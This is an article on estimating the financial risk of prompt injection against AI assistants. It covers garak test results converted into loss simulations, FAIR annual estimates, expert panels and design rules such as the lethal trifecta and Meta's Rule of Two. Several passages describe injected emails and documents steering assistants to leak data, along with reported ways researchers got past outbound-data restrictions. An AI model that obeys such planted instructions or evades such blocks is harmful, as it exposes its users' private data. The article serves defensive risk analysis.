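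In each run, the computer first simulates whether the attack succeeds, using the probability from Laplace's rule. If the attack fails, the loss is zero. If it succeeds, the computer draws a loss at random from the triangular distribution. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for each attack and each set-up, and took the average loss as the expected loss. The table gives the number of successful test attacks, then the expected loss.

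| Attack (attempts) | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data (50) | 50 / $181,223 | 0 / $3,157 | 0 / $3,685 | 50 / $180,077 |
| Latent injection (160) | 160 / $73,310 | 18 / $8,856 | 160 / $73,043 | 160 / $73,048 |
| Prompt injection (500) | 500 / $53,718 | 0 / $94 | 500 / $53,682 | 500 / $53,613 |
| Attack generation (25) | 1 / $2,598 | 2 / $3,838 | 0 / $1,208 | 1 / $2,624 |
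| Divergence (180) | 138 / $2,863 | 146 / $3,021 | 138 / $2,807 | 143 / $2,894 |
| **Total expected loss** | **$313,712** | **$18,966** | **$134,425** | **$312,256** |

Latent injection is the only indirect attack, and it accounts for 23 per cent of the loss without controls. The personal-data attacks account for more than half. For a company worried about malicious documents, the relevant row is therefore the second, where redaction has no effect.

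### The same averages by hand

The mean of a triangle distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three. For personal data on the unprotected service, the expected loss is therefore

51/52 × (5,000 + 50,000 + 500,000) ÷ 3 = $181,442

The simulated figure is $181,223. The same calculation for all five attacks gives a total of $313,645, $67 less than the simulated total. Simulation shows how widely losses vary, but it isn't needed to calculate the average.

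For the output filter, the hand calculation is more reliable than the simulation. With the filter, the number of successful attacks was unchanged for four of the five kinds and rose from 138 to 143 for divergence, so the expected loss should rise by about $100. The published total instead falls by $1,456 because of sampling error. Even with 10,000 draws, the average for personal data alone typically varies by about $1,100 from one simulation to another.

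In the personal-data calculation, the expected loss depends most on the assumed highest loss, which accounts for $500,000 of the $555,000 in the formula's brackets. Doubling that value would raise the expected loss to about $345,000, whereas halving the most likely loss would lower it by less than 5 per cent.

Moulton and colleagues say the loss ranges come from IBM's 2024 report on the cost of data breaches, but they also call them estimates. They don't show how they derived a separate range for each attack from general breach costs. The highest loss is probably the hardest of the three values to judge, because it describes an event that few companies have experienced.

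### Loss exceedance curves

A loss exceedance curve shows, for every amount of money, the chance of losing more than that. For any amount L above the most likely loss, the triangle gives

chance of losing more than L = probability of success × (highest - L)² ÷ ((highest - lowest) × (highest - most likely))

A single personal-data attack then has these chances:

| Loss greater than | No control | Access control or redaction |
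|---|---|---|
| $0 | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| $100,000 | 70.4% | 1.4% |
| $200,000 | 39.6% | 0.8% |
| $300,000 | 17.6% | 0.35% |
| $400,000 | 4.4% | 0.09% |
| $500,000 | 0% | 0% |

A company that can absorb a loss of $200,000 but not one of $400,000 learns more from this table than from the average of $181,442. The zeros in the last row result from the researchers' assumption that losses cannot exceed $500,000.

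Both controls divide every probability of success by 51, because the simulation doesn't let a control change anything else. This may undervalue redaction. If an injected instruction makes the model send its retrieved text to an outsider, the loss should be smaller when redaction has already removed the names, but the simulation still draws it from the same range as before.

Moulton and colleagues draw a separate curve for each attack. Simulation would be more useful for a curve of the combined loss. The average losses from several attacks can be added up, but no equally simple formula gives the chance that the total loss exceeds a given amount.

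### Return on control

To compare the benefit of each control with its cost, Moulton and colleagues calculate

return on control = (expected loss without the control - expected loss with it) ÷ cost of the control

They assume that every control costs $30,000, so differences in return reflect only differences in expected loss. The return is then about 9.8 for access control, 6.0 for redaction and 0.05 for the output filter.

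A control breaks even at 1. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) gives the more common formula before proposing refinements. That formula subtracts the cost before dividing by it, so a control breaks even at 0. The filter then returns -0.95, which makes it clearer that the company would lose 95 cents of every dollar it spent.

The common formula also starts from an expected *annual* loss. In one of Stogner and Voicu's examples, a bank pays $1 million over three years for an email filter that lowers the expected loss from $850,000 to $283,000 a year. The bank saves $1.7 million in total, a return of 70 per cent. But their return for the first year is wrong. They get 21 per cent by comparing the initial cost of $700,000 with the whole $850,000 loss. Comparing it with the $567,000 that the filter saves gives -19 per cent.

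### Where the year is missing

Moulton and colleagues call the $30,000 an annualised cost, but they calculate the return by dividing the saving from one attack of each kind by that cost. The result is an annual return only if the company faces exactly one such set of attacks a year. With one set every 20 years, access control would save about $14,700 a year, less than half its cost. With ten sets a year, its return would be 98 instead of 9.8.

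The published returns can still be read as break-even attack frequencies. Access control pays for itself if a set of attacks arrives at least once every 9.8 years, and redaction pays for itself if one arrives at least once every six years. The study has no data on whether attacks are that frequent.

The exceedance curves need the same correction. If a personal-data attack occurs once every ten years on average, the chance of losing more than $200,000 to one in a given year is about 4 per cent, not the 40 per cent shown on the curve.

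Such a simulation can also include a frequency, as in *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* (2014), which simulated an annual loss using triangle distributions for both the loss and the frequency. Finding a frequency to use is harder, and is a matter for a full annual estimate.

The frequency also has to count loss events, not prompts. If someone sent the service 50 personal-data prompts in one afternoon, all 50 would be extracting records from the same collection, and a company would normally investigate and pay for them as a single breach. Multiplying the expected loss per attack by 50 would count that breach 50 times and give $9.1 million.

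### What garak counts as a success

Most of the attacks count as successful if the model produces certain text. In the latent-injection tests, garak puts the injected instruction inside a ready-made document, such as a report or a CV, and includes that document in the prompt. The attack succeeds if a specific phrase appears in the reply. The direct tests listed in garak's *Prompt injection* try to make the model express hatred of humans or a wish to kill them.

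The latent-injection tests measure whether a model obeys planted text, but not whether the search would retrieve it, and they cause no financial loss. Moulton and colleagues assign an average loss of about $74,000 to every success. To justify that figure, they would need evidence that a model that repeats a harmless phrase would also carry out a damaging instruction, and that no other control would stop it. Earlier tests showed that agents can obey a harmless instruction much more often than a harmful one.

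The tool's own documentation is even more cautious. It states that garak's results do not have scientific validity and warns against comparing scores from different probes (garak's name for groups of tests). The scores show only that a higher pass rate on the same probe is better. Moulton and colleagues convert the scores into dollars and add them, which compares different probes despite this warning. The sum may also count some losses twice, because an injection that extracts personal data could belong in two rows of the table.

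The 100 per cent success rate against the small DeepSeek model does not hold for every model on related tests. In one record from AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model failed 92 of 256 attempts (36 per cent) in a latent-injection test. In another AVID (2026) record, Kimi K2 failed 172 of 256 attempts (67 per cent) in a different test. These two results can't be compared with each other.

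A more resistant model also makes each control less valuable. Suppose the personal-data, latent and prompt attacks each succeeded 5 per cent of the time. Their combined expected loss would be about $15,600, so even a perfect control costing $30,000 would save only 0.52 times its cost if the set of attacks occurred once a year. The probability of success could rise again if attackers adapted to a defence.

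### Access control with no authorised users

Moulton and colleagues modelled access control by making the personal data unreachable for every request, so the service leaked none of it. In a real company, some employees need the data, and an injection that reaches one of their sessions can use their permissions.

The drop in successful injections is harder to explain. Successful prompt injections fell from 500 to none and latent injections from 160 to 18, although garak places both kinds of instruction in the prompt rather than the collection. The prompts evidently still reached the model, because the divergence attacks succeeded about as often as before.

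The cause may be a difference between the service's two ways of answering. For example, if the service returned the prompt along with the answer whenever it had retrieved something, garak would find the set phrase in every reply, whatever the model did. That would explain the 500 successes out of 500, but so would a model that followed every injected instruction. A rerun could settle the question, since Moulton and colleagues have published their code and garak logs every prompt and reply.

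### When the ranking holds

It is safer to compare the controls than to use any of the dollar amounts, because the attacks, the model and the assumed losses were the same for every control. Access control and redaction both stopped all 50 personal-data attacks, but only access control reduced the injections, so it ranks first under almost any loss ranges. The output filter ranks last in the configuration tested, though Moulton and colleagues suggest that tuning or broader rules might improve it.

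The ranking is more sensitive to who uses the service. Suppose access control gives no protection in sessions where the user may see the data, while redaction works equally well for everyone. If 20 per cent of attacks reach such sessions, the expected loss with access control is

0.2 × $313,712 + 0.8 × $18,966 = $77,915

This is still well below the $134,425 for redaction. The two losses are equal at about 39 per cent, and above that redaction has the lower expected loss. In a payroll department, where most users may see personal data, redaction could rank first, although it might prevent staff from doing their work.

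Return on control also depends on the assumed price. If redaction costs $30,000, it has a higher return than access control when access control costs more than about $49,000. Access control may still be the better purchase. At $60,000 and one set of attacks a year, its return would be only 4.9, but it would save about $235,000 after its cost, compared with $149,000 for redaction.

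## An annual loss estimate for a company assistant

To turn a loss per attack into a loss per year, a company has to estimate how often attacks succeed. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), which describes a method for estimating losses from security incidents, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. Under the assumptions below, an invented company whose assistant reads email and shared files would lose about $13,000 a year on average, almost all of it in a few bad years.

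### How FAIR divides a loss

FAIR calculates the event frequency from how often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss and the probability that such an action causes one, called susceptibility. For an assistant, the action is sending or planting a malicious text. Susceptibility combines the later factors in the chain: retrieval, obedience and controls.

The standard also lets the analyst divide the estimate more finely, by ranking attackers by capability and comparing them with the strength of the defence. A defence rated at the 80th percentile stops every attacker below that level and none above it. This doesn't suit a language model well, because the model may follow the instructions in an email on one run and ignore them on the next. The FAIR Institute doesn't require the finer division, so the company can estimate the three probabilities directly.

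FAIR separates primary losses, which follow directly from the event, from secondary losses, which come from the reactions of customers, regulators and others. The six forms of loss are lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, fines and judgments, damage to reputation and loss of competitive advantage. Secondary losses follow only some events but are often larger. Suppose every event costs $80,000 to investigate and clean up, and one in four also leads to legal claims that average $1.8 million. The mean loss is $80,000 + 0.25 × $1.8 million = $530,000, although three events in four cost only $80,000.

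The analyst first has to define the loss event. *A FAIR perspective on generative AI risks and frameworks*, an article by the security team at the software company Elastic, does this for a customer service chatbot. The threat is prompt injection, the asset is sensitive data and the loss event is the extraction of that data. The loss event for the invented company is broader. It occurs whenever text that an outsider wrote for the assistant makes it disclose information, change a record or send a message, and the company loses money as a result.

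### Five assumptions

Every number in this table is an assumption. Each range is meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, except the last, which describes how losses vary between events.

| Input | Assumed 90% range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.5 to 20 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Probability of retrieval | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Probability that the model obeys | 0.005 to 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
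| Probability that no control stops it | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Loss per event | $20,000 to $2 million | $200,000 | $533,000 |

Each attempt is one malicious text, so the obedience figure covers all the times the assistant is likely to read that text. The obedience range is close to the one from the public red-team competition, which ran from 0.5 per cent for the most robust model to 8.5 per cent for the least robust.

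The medians and means assume that each input has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. This suits quantities that people judge in multiples, such as "ten times more or ten times less". Three formulas convert a 90 per cent range:

median = √(low × high)

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations spanned by the middle 90 per cent of a bell curve. For attempts, the median is √(0.5 × 20) = 3.16, σ is 1.12 and the mean is 5.93.

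### Thirteen thousand dollars a year

If the inputs are independent, the company doesn't need a simulation for the main results. Multiplying the medians gives the median event frequency, and multiplying the means gives the mean:

median frequency = 3.16 × 0.245 × 0.0224 × 0.4 = 0.0069 a year

mean frequency = 5.93 × 0.284 × 0.0339 × 0.437 = 0.025 a year

The median frequency is one event in about 144 years, and the mean is one in about 40 years. The 90 per cent range runs from 0.0005 to 0.096 events a year, or from one event in 2,000 years to about one in ten years. Multiplying the mean frequency by the mean loss gives an expected annual loss of about $13,300.

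The mean frequency is 3.6 times the median because the true frequency could be 0.09 above the median but can't be much more than 0.007 below it. About 79 per cent of the distribution lies below the mean.

The company would have no event in about 98 years out of 100, so its typical annual loss is zero. In the other years, it would usually have one event. The median cost of an event is $200,000 and the mean is $533,000. The chance of an event costing more than $1 million is about 0.3 per cent a year.

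A common shortcut is to multiply the best guesses. Multiplying the five medians gives $1,386 a year, about a tenth of the expected loss, because it leaves out the unlikely combinations that account for most of that loss.

### Why probabilities need a cap

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it can produce values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. With the assumed ranges, about 2 per cent of random draws contain at least one such value.

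Analysts usually replace any such value with 1. Here this lowers the expected annual loss by only about 1 per cent, but the effect is larger when a range is wide and close to 1. A beta distribution avoids the problem because it stays between 0 and 1, but the simple formulas above no longer apply to it.

### When two inputs rise together

The assumption that attempts and obedience are independent is doubtful. A company with valuable data may attract more attempts, and from more skilled attackers, whose texts the model obeys more often. If the logarithms of attempts and obedience have a correlation of 0.5, the median frequency stays at 0.0069, but the mean rises from 0.025 to 0.042 and the expected annual loss from $13,300 to about $22,100. The mean rises because high values now tend to occur together, and their large products raise the average more than the small products of paired low values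 reduce it.

The correlation could also be negative. A company that receives many attempts may mostly get crude text copied from the internet, which the model rarely follows. At a correlation of -0.5, the expected annual loss falls to about $8,000. The company therefore can't treat $13,300 as a cautious figure unless it has reason to believe the factors are unrelated.

### What to measure first

The frequency is a product of independent inputs, so the variance of its logarithm is the sum of the variances of the inputs' logarithms. Each input's share of that sum is the share of the uncertainty that comes from that input. The last column shows how wide the 90 per cent range for the frequency would be if the company knew that input exactly. At present, the top of the range is 193 times the bottom.

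| Input | Variance of its logarithm (σ²) | Share of total | Top ÷ bottom if known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.26 | 49% | 43 |
| Obedience | 0.83 | 32% | 76 |
| Retrieval | 0.30 | 12% | 141 |
| Not stopped | 0.18 | 7% | 161 |

The company should first try to count attempts, for instance by searching the past year's email and shared files with the kind of phrase search used on web pages. Even a rough count could show whether the number is closer to one or to 20. The company should then measure how often the assistant obeys injected instructions, which is probably easier because it can run the tests itself.

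These shares can help decide what to measure, but not how to spend money on defences. The controls contribute least to the uncertainty, yet halving the probability that no control intervenes would halve the expected loss, just as halving the number of attempts would.

### One red-team result

Suppose the company puts 200 independent test injections into the assistant's input and the model obeys two. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the obedience rates in the assumed range that make this result more probable. The chance of the model obeying exactly two is 27 per cent if the true rate is 1 per cent, but only 0.2 per cent if the true rate is 5 per cent. The upper part of the assumed range therefore loses most of its weight.

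| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for obedience | 0.5% to 10% | 0.5% to 2.6% |
| Mean obedience | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Mean frequency a year | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Expected annual loss | $13,300 | $5,400 |
| Attempts' share of the uncertainty | 49% | 63% |

One test lowered the estimate of expected loss by more than half without making the assistant any safer. Further tests of how often the assistant obeys injected instructions would now be less useful, because nearly two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of injection attempts.

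The new range is valid only if the test injections were as good as those real attackers would send. If one real attempt in 20 were a rehearsed attack that worked half the time, and the test were accurate for the rest, mean obedience would be 3.8 per cent and the expected annual loss would be about $14,900, which is higher than the estimate before the test. A company that hasn't tried attacks tailored to its assistant should keep a higher upper end for its range.

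### Ranges from people

A company that has no measurements has to ask people for ranges, and people can learn to give better ones. An estimator is calibrated if about 90 per cent of their 90 per cent ranges contain the true value. The company can check this with 20 questions whose answers it knows, such as how many external emails arrived last month. A calibrated estimator would get about 18 right, and 15 or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time.

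Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which can make a risk look smaller as well as more certain than it is. Suppose the expert who gave 0.5 to 10 per cent for obedience is right only 70 per cent of the time when claiming to be 90 per cent sure. Widening the range to match that record gives roughly 0.2 to 24 per cent, and the expected annual loss rises from about $13,000 to more than $23,000, even with probabilities capped at 1.

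A panel can catch errors that one person would miss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert revises their own. During the discussion, a moderator might find that one expert had counted every malicious email as an attempt, while another had counted only those that got past the spam filter.

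The last step is to combine the experts' answers. For each run of the simulation, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random and use that expert's ranges for every input, rather than averaging the answers. If one expert puts obedience near 1 per cent and another puts it near 10 per cent, the average is about 5.5 per cent, which neither believes. Picking one expert per run preserves this disagreement in the final distribution, along with any links between one expert's answers.

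### SaferAI's method

Murray and most of the co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies the management of AI risk. Their method combines expert judgement with attack steps and benchmark results, and has six stages:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, steps that must succeed and damage per success.
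3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past incidents and other data.
4. Choose benchmarks that are relevant to each step.
5. Ask experts how the values would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The fifth stage lets the researchers update the risk estimate when a more capable AI system comes out. Experts give estimates for about five levels of difficulty. The researchers interpolate between them, and can then use the new system's benchmark score to find its values without reconvening the panel.

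*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, with a panel of nine experts for one of them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while a quantity has no upper limit. The number of attempts is also the largest source of uncertainty for the invented company.

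SaferAI built the method for AI misuse, in which the attacker uses an AI system, whereas prompt injection is an attack on the AI system itself. The two benchmarks in the cyber study, Cybench and BountyBench, test how well a system performs security tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether an office assistant follows instructions in a malicious email. They could be relevant to the number of attempts if better AI tools attract more attackers.

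A company could keep the structure and change the benchmark. It might ask its panel, "If a model obeys 1 per cent of the attacks in this injection benchmark, what share of real attempts will our assistant obey?" and then repeat the question for 0.1 and 5 per cent. This would use the experts' judgement better than having them guess the rate from nothing, because they would have to consider how far the company's tools and attackers differ from those in the benchmark.

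There is little evidence that the method produces accurate numbers. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave a cybersecurity expert to review, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that one reviewer could spot implausible numbers, but not that the other nine were right. The method also takes each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario, which is hard to justify for a risk of $13,000 a year. Because of this workload, the researchers also tried language models as simulated experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the models' probabilities were close to the human panel's, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower.

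### What an incident costs

The assumed loss of $20,000 to $2 million can be compared with three sets of records. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses US cyber-insurance claims. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses incidents found in public records, such as company filings and lawsuits. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises the company's yearly survey of organisations that have had a breach.

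| Source | Median loss | Large losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, claims from 2019 to 2025 | $83,000 | 10% above $920,000, 2.5% above $5 million | Seven figures, not published |
| Cyentia Institute, incidents from 2015 to 2024 | $603,000 | 5% above $32 million | $14 million |
| IBM, 602 breached organisations, 2025 to 2026 | Not given | Not given | $4.99 million |

The medians differ by a factor of seven because the samples contain different events. A small incident may lead to an insurance claim but not to a lawsuit or a public filing. Verizon does not report its mean because a few huge claims would make it a misleading guide to a typical loss. That is a good reason to report the median, but calculating an expected annual loss requires the mean.

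Both sets of records probably understate the loss per incident. Insurance claims omit losses the policy doesn't cover, and public records often miss indirect costs such as damage to reputation.

The invented company's assumed median loss of $200,000 is higher than the median of the claims, but its upper tail is thinner. About 1 per cent of its events would cost more than $5 million, compared with 2.5 per cent of the claims. The tail strongly affects the mean. If one event in 50 cost $20 million, those events alone would contribute $400,000 to the mean loss.

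IBM, which sells security products, is the only one of the three to give a figure for prompt injection, an average of $5.89 million per incident. Using it as the mean loss would raise the expected annual loss from $13,300 to about $147,000. IBM (2026) says only, in the press release for the survey, that more than 20 per cent of the organisations, a little over 120, reported a breach of AI models or applications. Prompt injection can account for only some of these, and IBM doesn't say how many, so a few large cases could dominate the average. A year earlier, when the share was 13 per cent, IBM (2025) described the affected group as a small part of its sample.

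The survey covers only organisations that had a breach, so its 20 per cent can't be used as a yearly probability. The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical firm has a 9.3 per cent chance of at least one significant incident of any kind in a year. The invented company's chance of a harmful injection is about 2.2 per cent, nearly a quarter of that. This looks high for a single assistant, given how few confirmed cases are public, but the company's estimate also includes small events that would never become public.

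The figures also vary with company size, so a company should start from those for firms of its own size. Verizon gives a median of $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7 per cent of claims from firms with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24 per cent of claims from larger firms.

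The estimate should also reflect the kind of loss an injection would cause. Allianz's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) attributes more than half of the value of cyber claims to business interruption, while in Verizon's data the share is about 22 per cent. Leaking a mailbox doesn't normally halt a business, so a general average may include costs that an injection wouldn't cause. For an assistant that handles invoices, a closer comparison is business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a supplier and diverts a payment. The median claim is around $55,000, with rare cases near $10 million.

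On the other hand, injections may be expensive because they are hard to notice. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) gives an average cost of $5.65 million for breaches that lasted more than 200 days and $4.32 million for shorter ones.

### How much insurance would pay

Insurance moves part of the loss to an insurer but doesn't reduce the total. If the invented company had a policy covering these events, with a $100,000 deductible and a maximum payment of $1 million, the policy would pay about half of the mean loss of $533,000. The company would bear the other half, which consists of the first $100,000 of each event's loss and anything above $1.1 million.

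Claims data don't yet show how insurers treat losses caused by an AI assistant. Verizon's analysis sorts incidents into ransomware, business email compromise, and supply chain and third-party incidents. If an injected email made an assistant change a supplier's bank details, an insurer might well record the loss as business email compromise. Whether a policy pays depends on its wording, so a company should ask its insurer about a specific case, such as an assistant that uses its normal permissions to send customer records to a stranger. Until the company has an answer, it should leave insurance out of the estimate.

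### Is this false precision?

*Modelling cyber risk*, an article for risk managers at banks, reports the objection that the results of FAIR are still guesswork. Every input for the invented company is a guess. Writing the expected annual loss as $13,282 would therefore be too precise, and even "$13,000" doesn't show how wide the range is. If the mean loss per event is right, the assumed ranges for the other inputs allow an annual average from about $270 to $51,000.

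The choice of distribution adds uncertainty that the range doesn't include. Many FAIR users prefer PERT distributions, which take a lowest, a most likely and a highest value and have a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Using the ends of the five ranges as limits and the medians as most likely values gives an expected annual loss of about $10,200 instead of $13,300. The FAIR Institute doesn't prescribe a distribution. The Open Group, which publishes a standard for FAIR analysis, has dropped its separate rating for analysts' confidence and now expects analysts to express that confidence through their choice of distribution.

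A guess that looks neutral can distort the estimate more, because the result then depends mainly on how many steps the analyst divides the attack into. Where no data exist, Elastic suggests a range from 0 to 100 per cent, with 50 per cent as the most likely value. If the invented company did this for retrieval, obedience and controls, its mean frequency would be 5.93 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74 events a year, and its expected annual loss would be about $395,000. If it treated the three steps as one, the frequency would be 3.0 a year. If it divided them into six, the frequency would be 0.09.

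Ten years without an event would also be weak evidence that the final estimate was right. The company has a 93 per cent chance of such a period if the frequency is 0.007 a year, and still has a 37 per cent chance if it is 0.1 a year.

The best argument for stating the inputs is that they are easier to check. If a colleague thinks the model obeys 20 per cent of attempts and the estimator disagrees, they can run a test and see whose range contains the result. They can't test a rating of "high" this way, and ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* describes how the telecom company's security team reached the same conclusion about its own risk charts. Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing numbers, which let experts find exactly where they disagree. But they advise against using their own exact figures for decisions at this stage.

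A rough range is still enough for some decisions. Suppose a new control would halve the probability that an obeyed instruction gets through. It would save about $6,600 a year on average, and less than $26,000 even at the top of the frequency range. On these assumptions, the control is worth buying at $1,000 a year. At $50,000, it isn't worth buying unless the mean loss is much higher than $533,000. At $6,000, the estimate is too rough to justify either choice, and the company would do better to spend some of that money counting attempts.

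## Scoring impact alone

In the annual estimate, assuming that one injection attempt in 20 was a rehearsed attack nearly tripled the expected loss, and the company's tests couldn't show whether that assumption was right. Some security specialists avoid this problem by assuming that an injection will succeed. They consider only how much harm it could do and choose the system's permissions accordingly. They argue that a probability measured today means little against an attacker who can study the defence and adapt to it.

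David C takes much of this approach in his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. His design advice starts from the worst case, though he still recommends reducing the likelihood of an attack where possible and doesn't claim that this likelihood is impossible to estimate.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead of a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The office assistant fits this description because it can open the employee's mailbox and a stranger can't. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

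He therefore scores the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. An assessor can work this out without predicting the wording of the attack by listing the tools and asking what a criminal would do with them.

He bases his case partly on the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches, and he fears a similar wave of attacks if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

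Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is more dismissive of probabilities. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he calls 99 per cent a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will find the 1 per cent that gets through. He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that recommended AI engineers copy Victorian bridge builders, who built in extra strength to allow for unreliable iron. Willison thinks this is the wrong model for security, because attackers, unlike flaws in iron, deliberately target the weakest part of a defence.

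The argument for scoring impact alone holds for attackers who can test drafts against the same model, since they can discard the ones that fail. But an attacker who has to send a first draft untested still has a 1 per cent chance of success.

### What each rule forbids

OWASP's 2026 ranking comes with similar advice, which Invicti quotes as "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP tells designers to assume that injected text will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

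This principle doesn't forbid any particular design. More specifically, OWASP advises giving an agent as few tools, functions and permissions as possible. An assistant that only summarises email, for example, should have a mail tool that can't send. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* also lists checking permissions before retrieval and asking a person to approve sensitive, irreversible actions.

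Two other rules do forbid a specific combination. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on his list, says an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
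|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] The agent "can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Private data | "Access to your private data" | [B] It can have "access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Outside effects | A way to "externally communicate" that an attacker could use for theft | [C] It "can change state or communicate externally" |
| What the rule forbids | All three together | All three in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent |

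Willison's trifecta rule covers only data theft. Suppose an assistant reads strangers' emails and private files, and can delete the files but not send anything. The trifecta rule permits this design, but the Rule of Two forbids it without supervision because deleting a file changes state.

Meta counts sessions separately because a new session starts with an empty input. An agent could read the web in one session and handle private files in another. But Invicti points out that an injection saved to an agent's memory affects every later session that reads it. So if the second session can read notes from the first, the designer has to count those notes as untrustworthy input.

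David C quotes a third rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a person's level while it processes text from that person. Taken literally, this is the strictest of the three. A stranger can't search the employee's mailbox, so the assistant couldn't search it either while a stranger's email was in its input. It therefore couldn't compare a new supplier's invoice with earlier correspondence, which the other two rules allow as long as the assistant can't send or change anything.

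### One assistant, two designs

Meta illustrates its rule with a spam message that tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. Meta suggests blocking the attack by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, removing its access to private data, or restricting what it can send. Removing access to data was the most effective control in the loss simulation. But an accounts clerk who uses an assistant to check invoices needs it to read strangers' emails and private records, which leaves only the option of restricting what it can send.

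Suppose, then, that a company compares two versions of the clerk's assistant. Both can read the clerk's mailbox and a shared folder with the records of 10,000 customers. The first can also send email. The second can only display plain text, without links or images. The company estimates that a leak would cost $150 per customer, or $1.5 million. The clerk can approve payments of up to $60,000 alone, and a supplier would complain after one missing payment. (All these figures are invented.)

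| With the model assumed to obey | Can send data outside | Cannot send data outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable data | Mailbox, customer records, system prompt | The same |
| Available actions | Send email to any address, delete messages, display links and images | Display plain text to the clerk |
| Reversibility | The company can restore deleted messages but can't take back leaked records | The clerk can ignore a false answer but may not recover a payment made because of it |
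| Worst credible loss | $1,560,000 | $60,000 |

The larger figure is the cost of the leak plus one misdirected payment. Removing the ability to send data lowers the worst credible loss by $1.5 million, whichever model the company uses.

The first two rows should describe what the assistant can do, including actions its developers never intended. OpenAI (2026) warns in *Agent security in the enterprise* that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. The clerk's login lets the clerk email customer records to an auditor, so an assistant with the same login can email them to a criminal. The table includes the system prompt because OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers can discover hidden text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that a system can also leak data from logs and stored memories.

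### False answers remain

The safer assistant can still present a criminal's account number as the supplier's. It can also leave a warning from the bank out of its summary, or tell the clerk to call a number the attacker controls.

The loss from a false account number is limited to $60,000 only because a second person has to approve larger payments. Without that requirement, the loss could be the entire account balance. The company can therefore reduce the impact of an injection by tightening its payment rules, without changing the assistant.

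Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, which it classes as a lower-consequence outcome. That classification is reasonable for many email assistants, but not for every system that only gives answers. The rule would permit a healthcare assistant that can't send or change anything, but the assistant could still give a doctor false advice about a dose, and the patient could die.

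OpenAI sells a version of the safer design, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which has been available since June 2026. It limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, says an injection in a web page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer.

### When "cannot send" is wrong

The $1.5 million difference depends on the second assistant really being unable to send data. Willison has collected several cases in which researchers got around such a restriction:

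- In September 2025, a Salesforce agent could load images only from approved addresses, but the registration of one address had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data there.
- In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved services. One of them was Anthropic's own, where an attacker could collect stolen files in an account of their own.
- In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Opening such an email could send data to an outside website.

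If the company assumes that every restriction will fail too, both designs have a worst loss of $1.56 million and the comparison is useless. To prefer the second design, it has to assume that the model will fail but the block on outgoing data will hold. Assuming that the block will hold is a judgement about likelihood. The company also judges likelihood when it counts only "credible" losses, because it leaves out losses that are possible but far-fetched.

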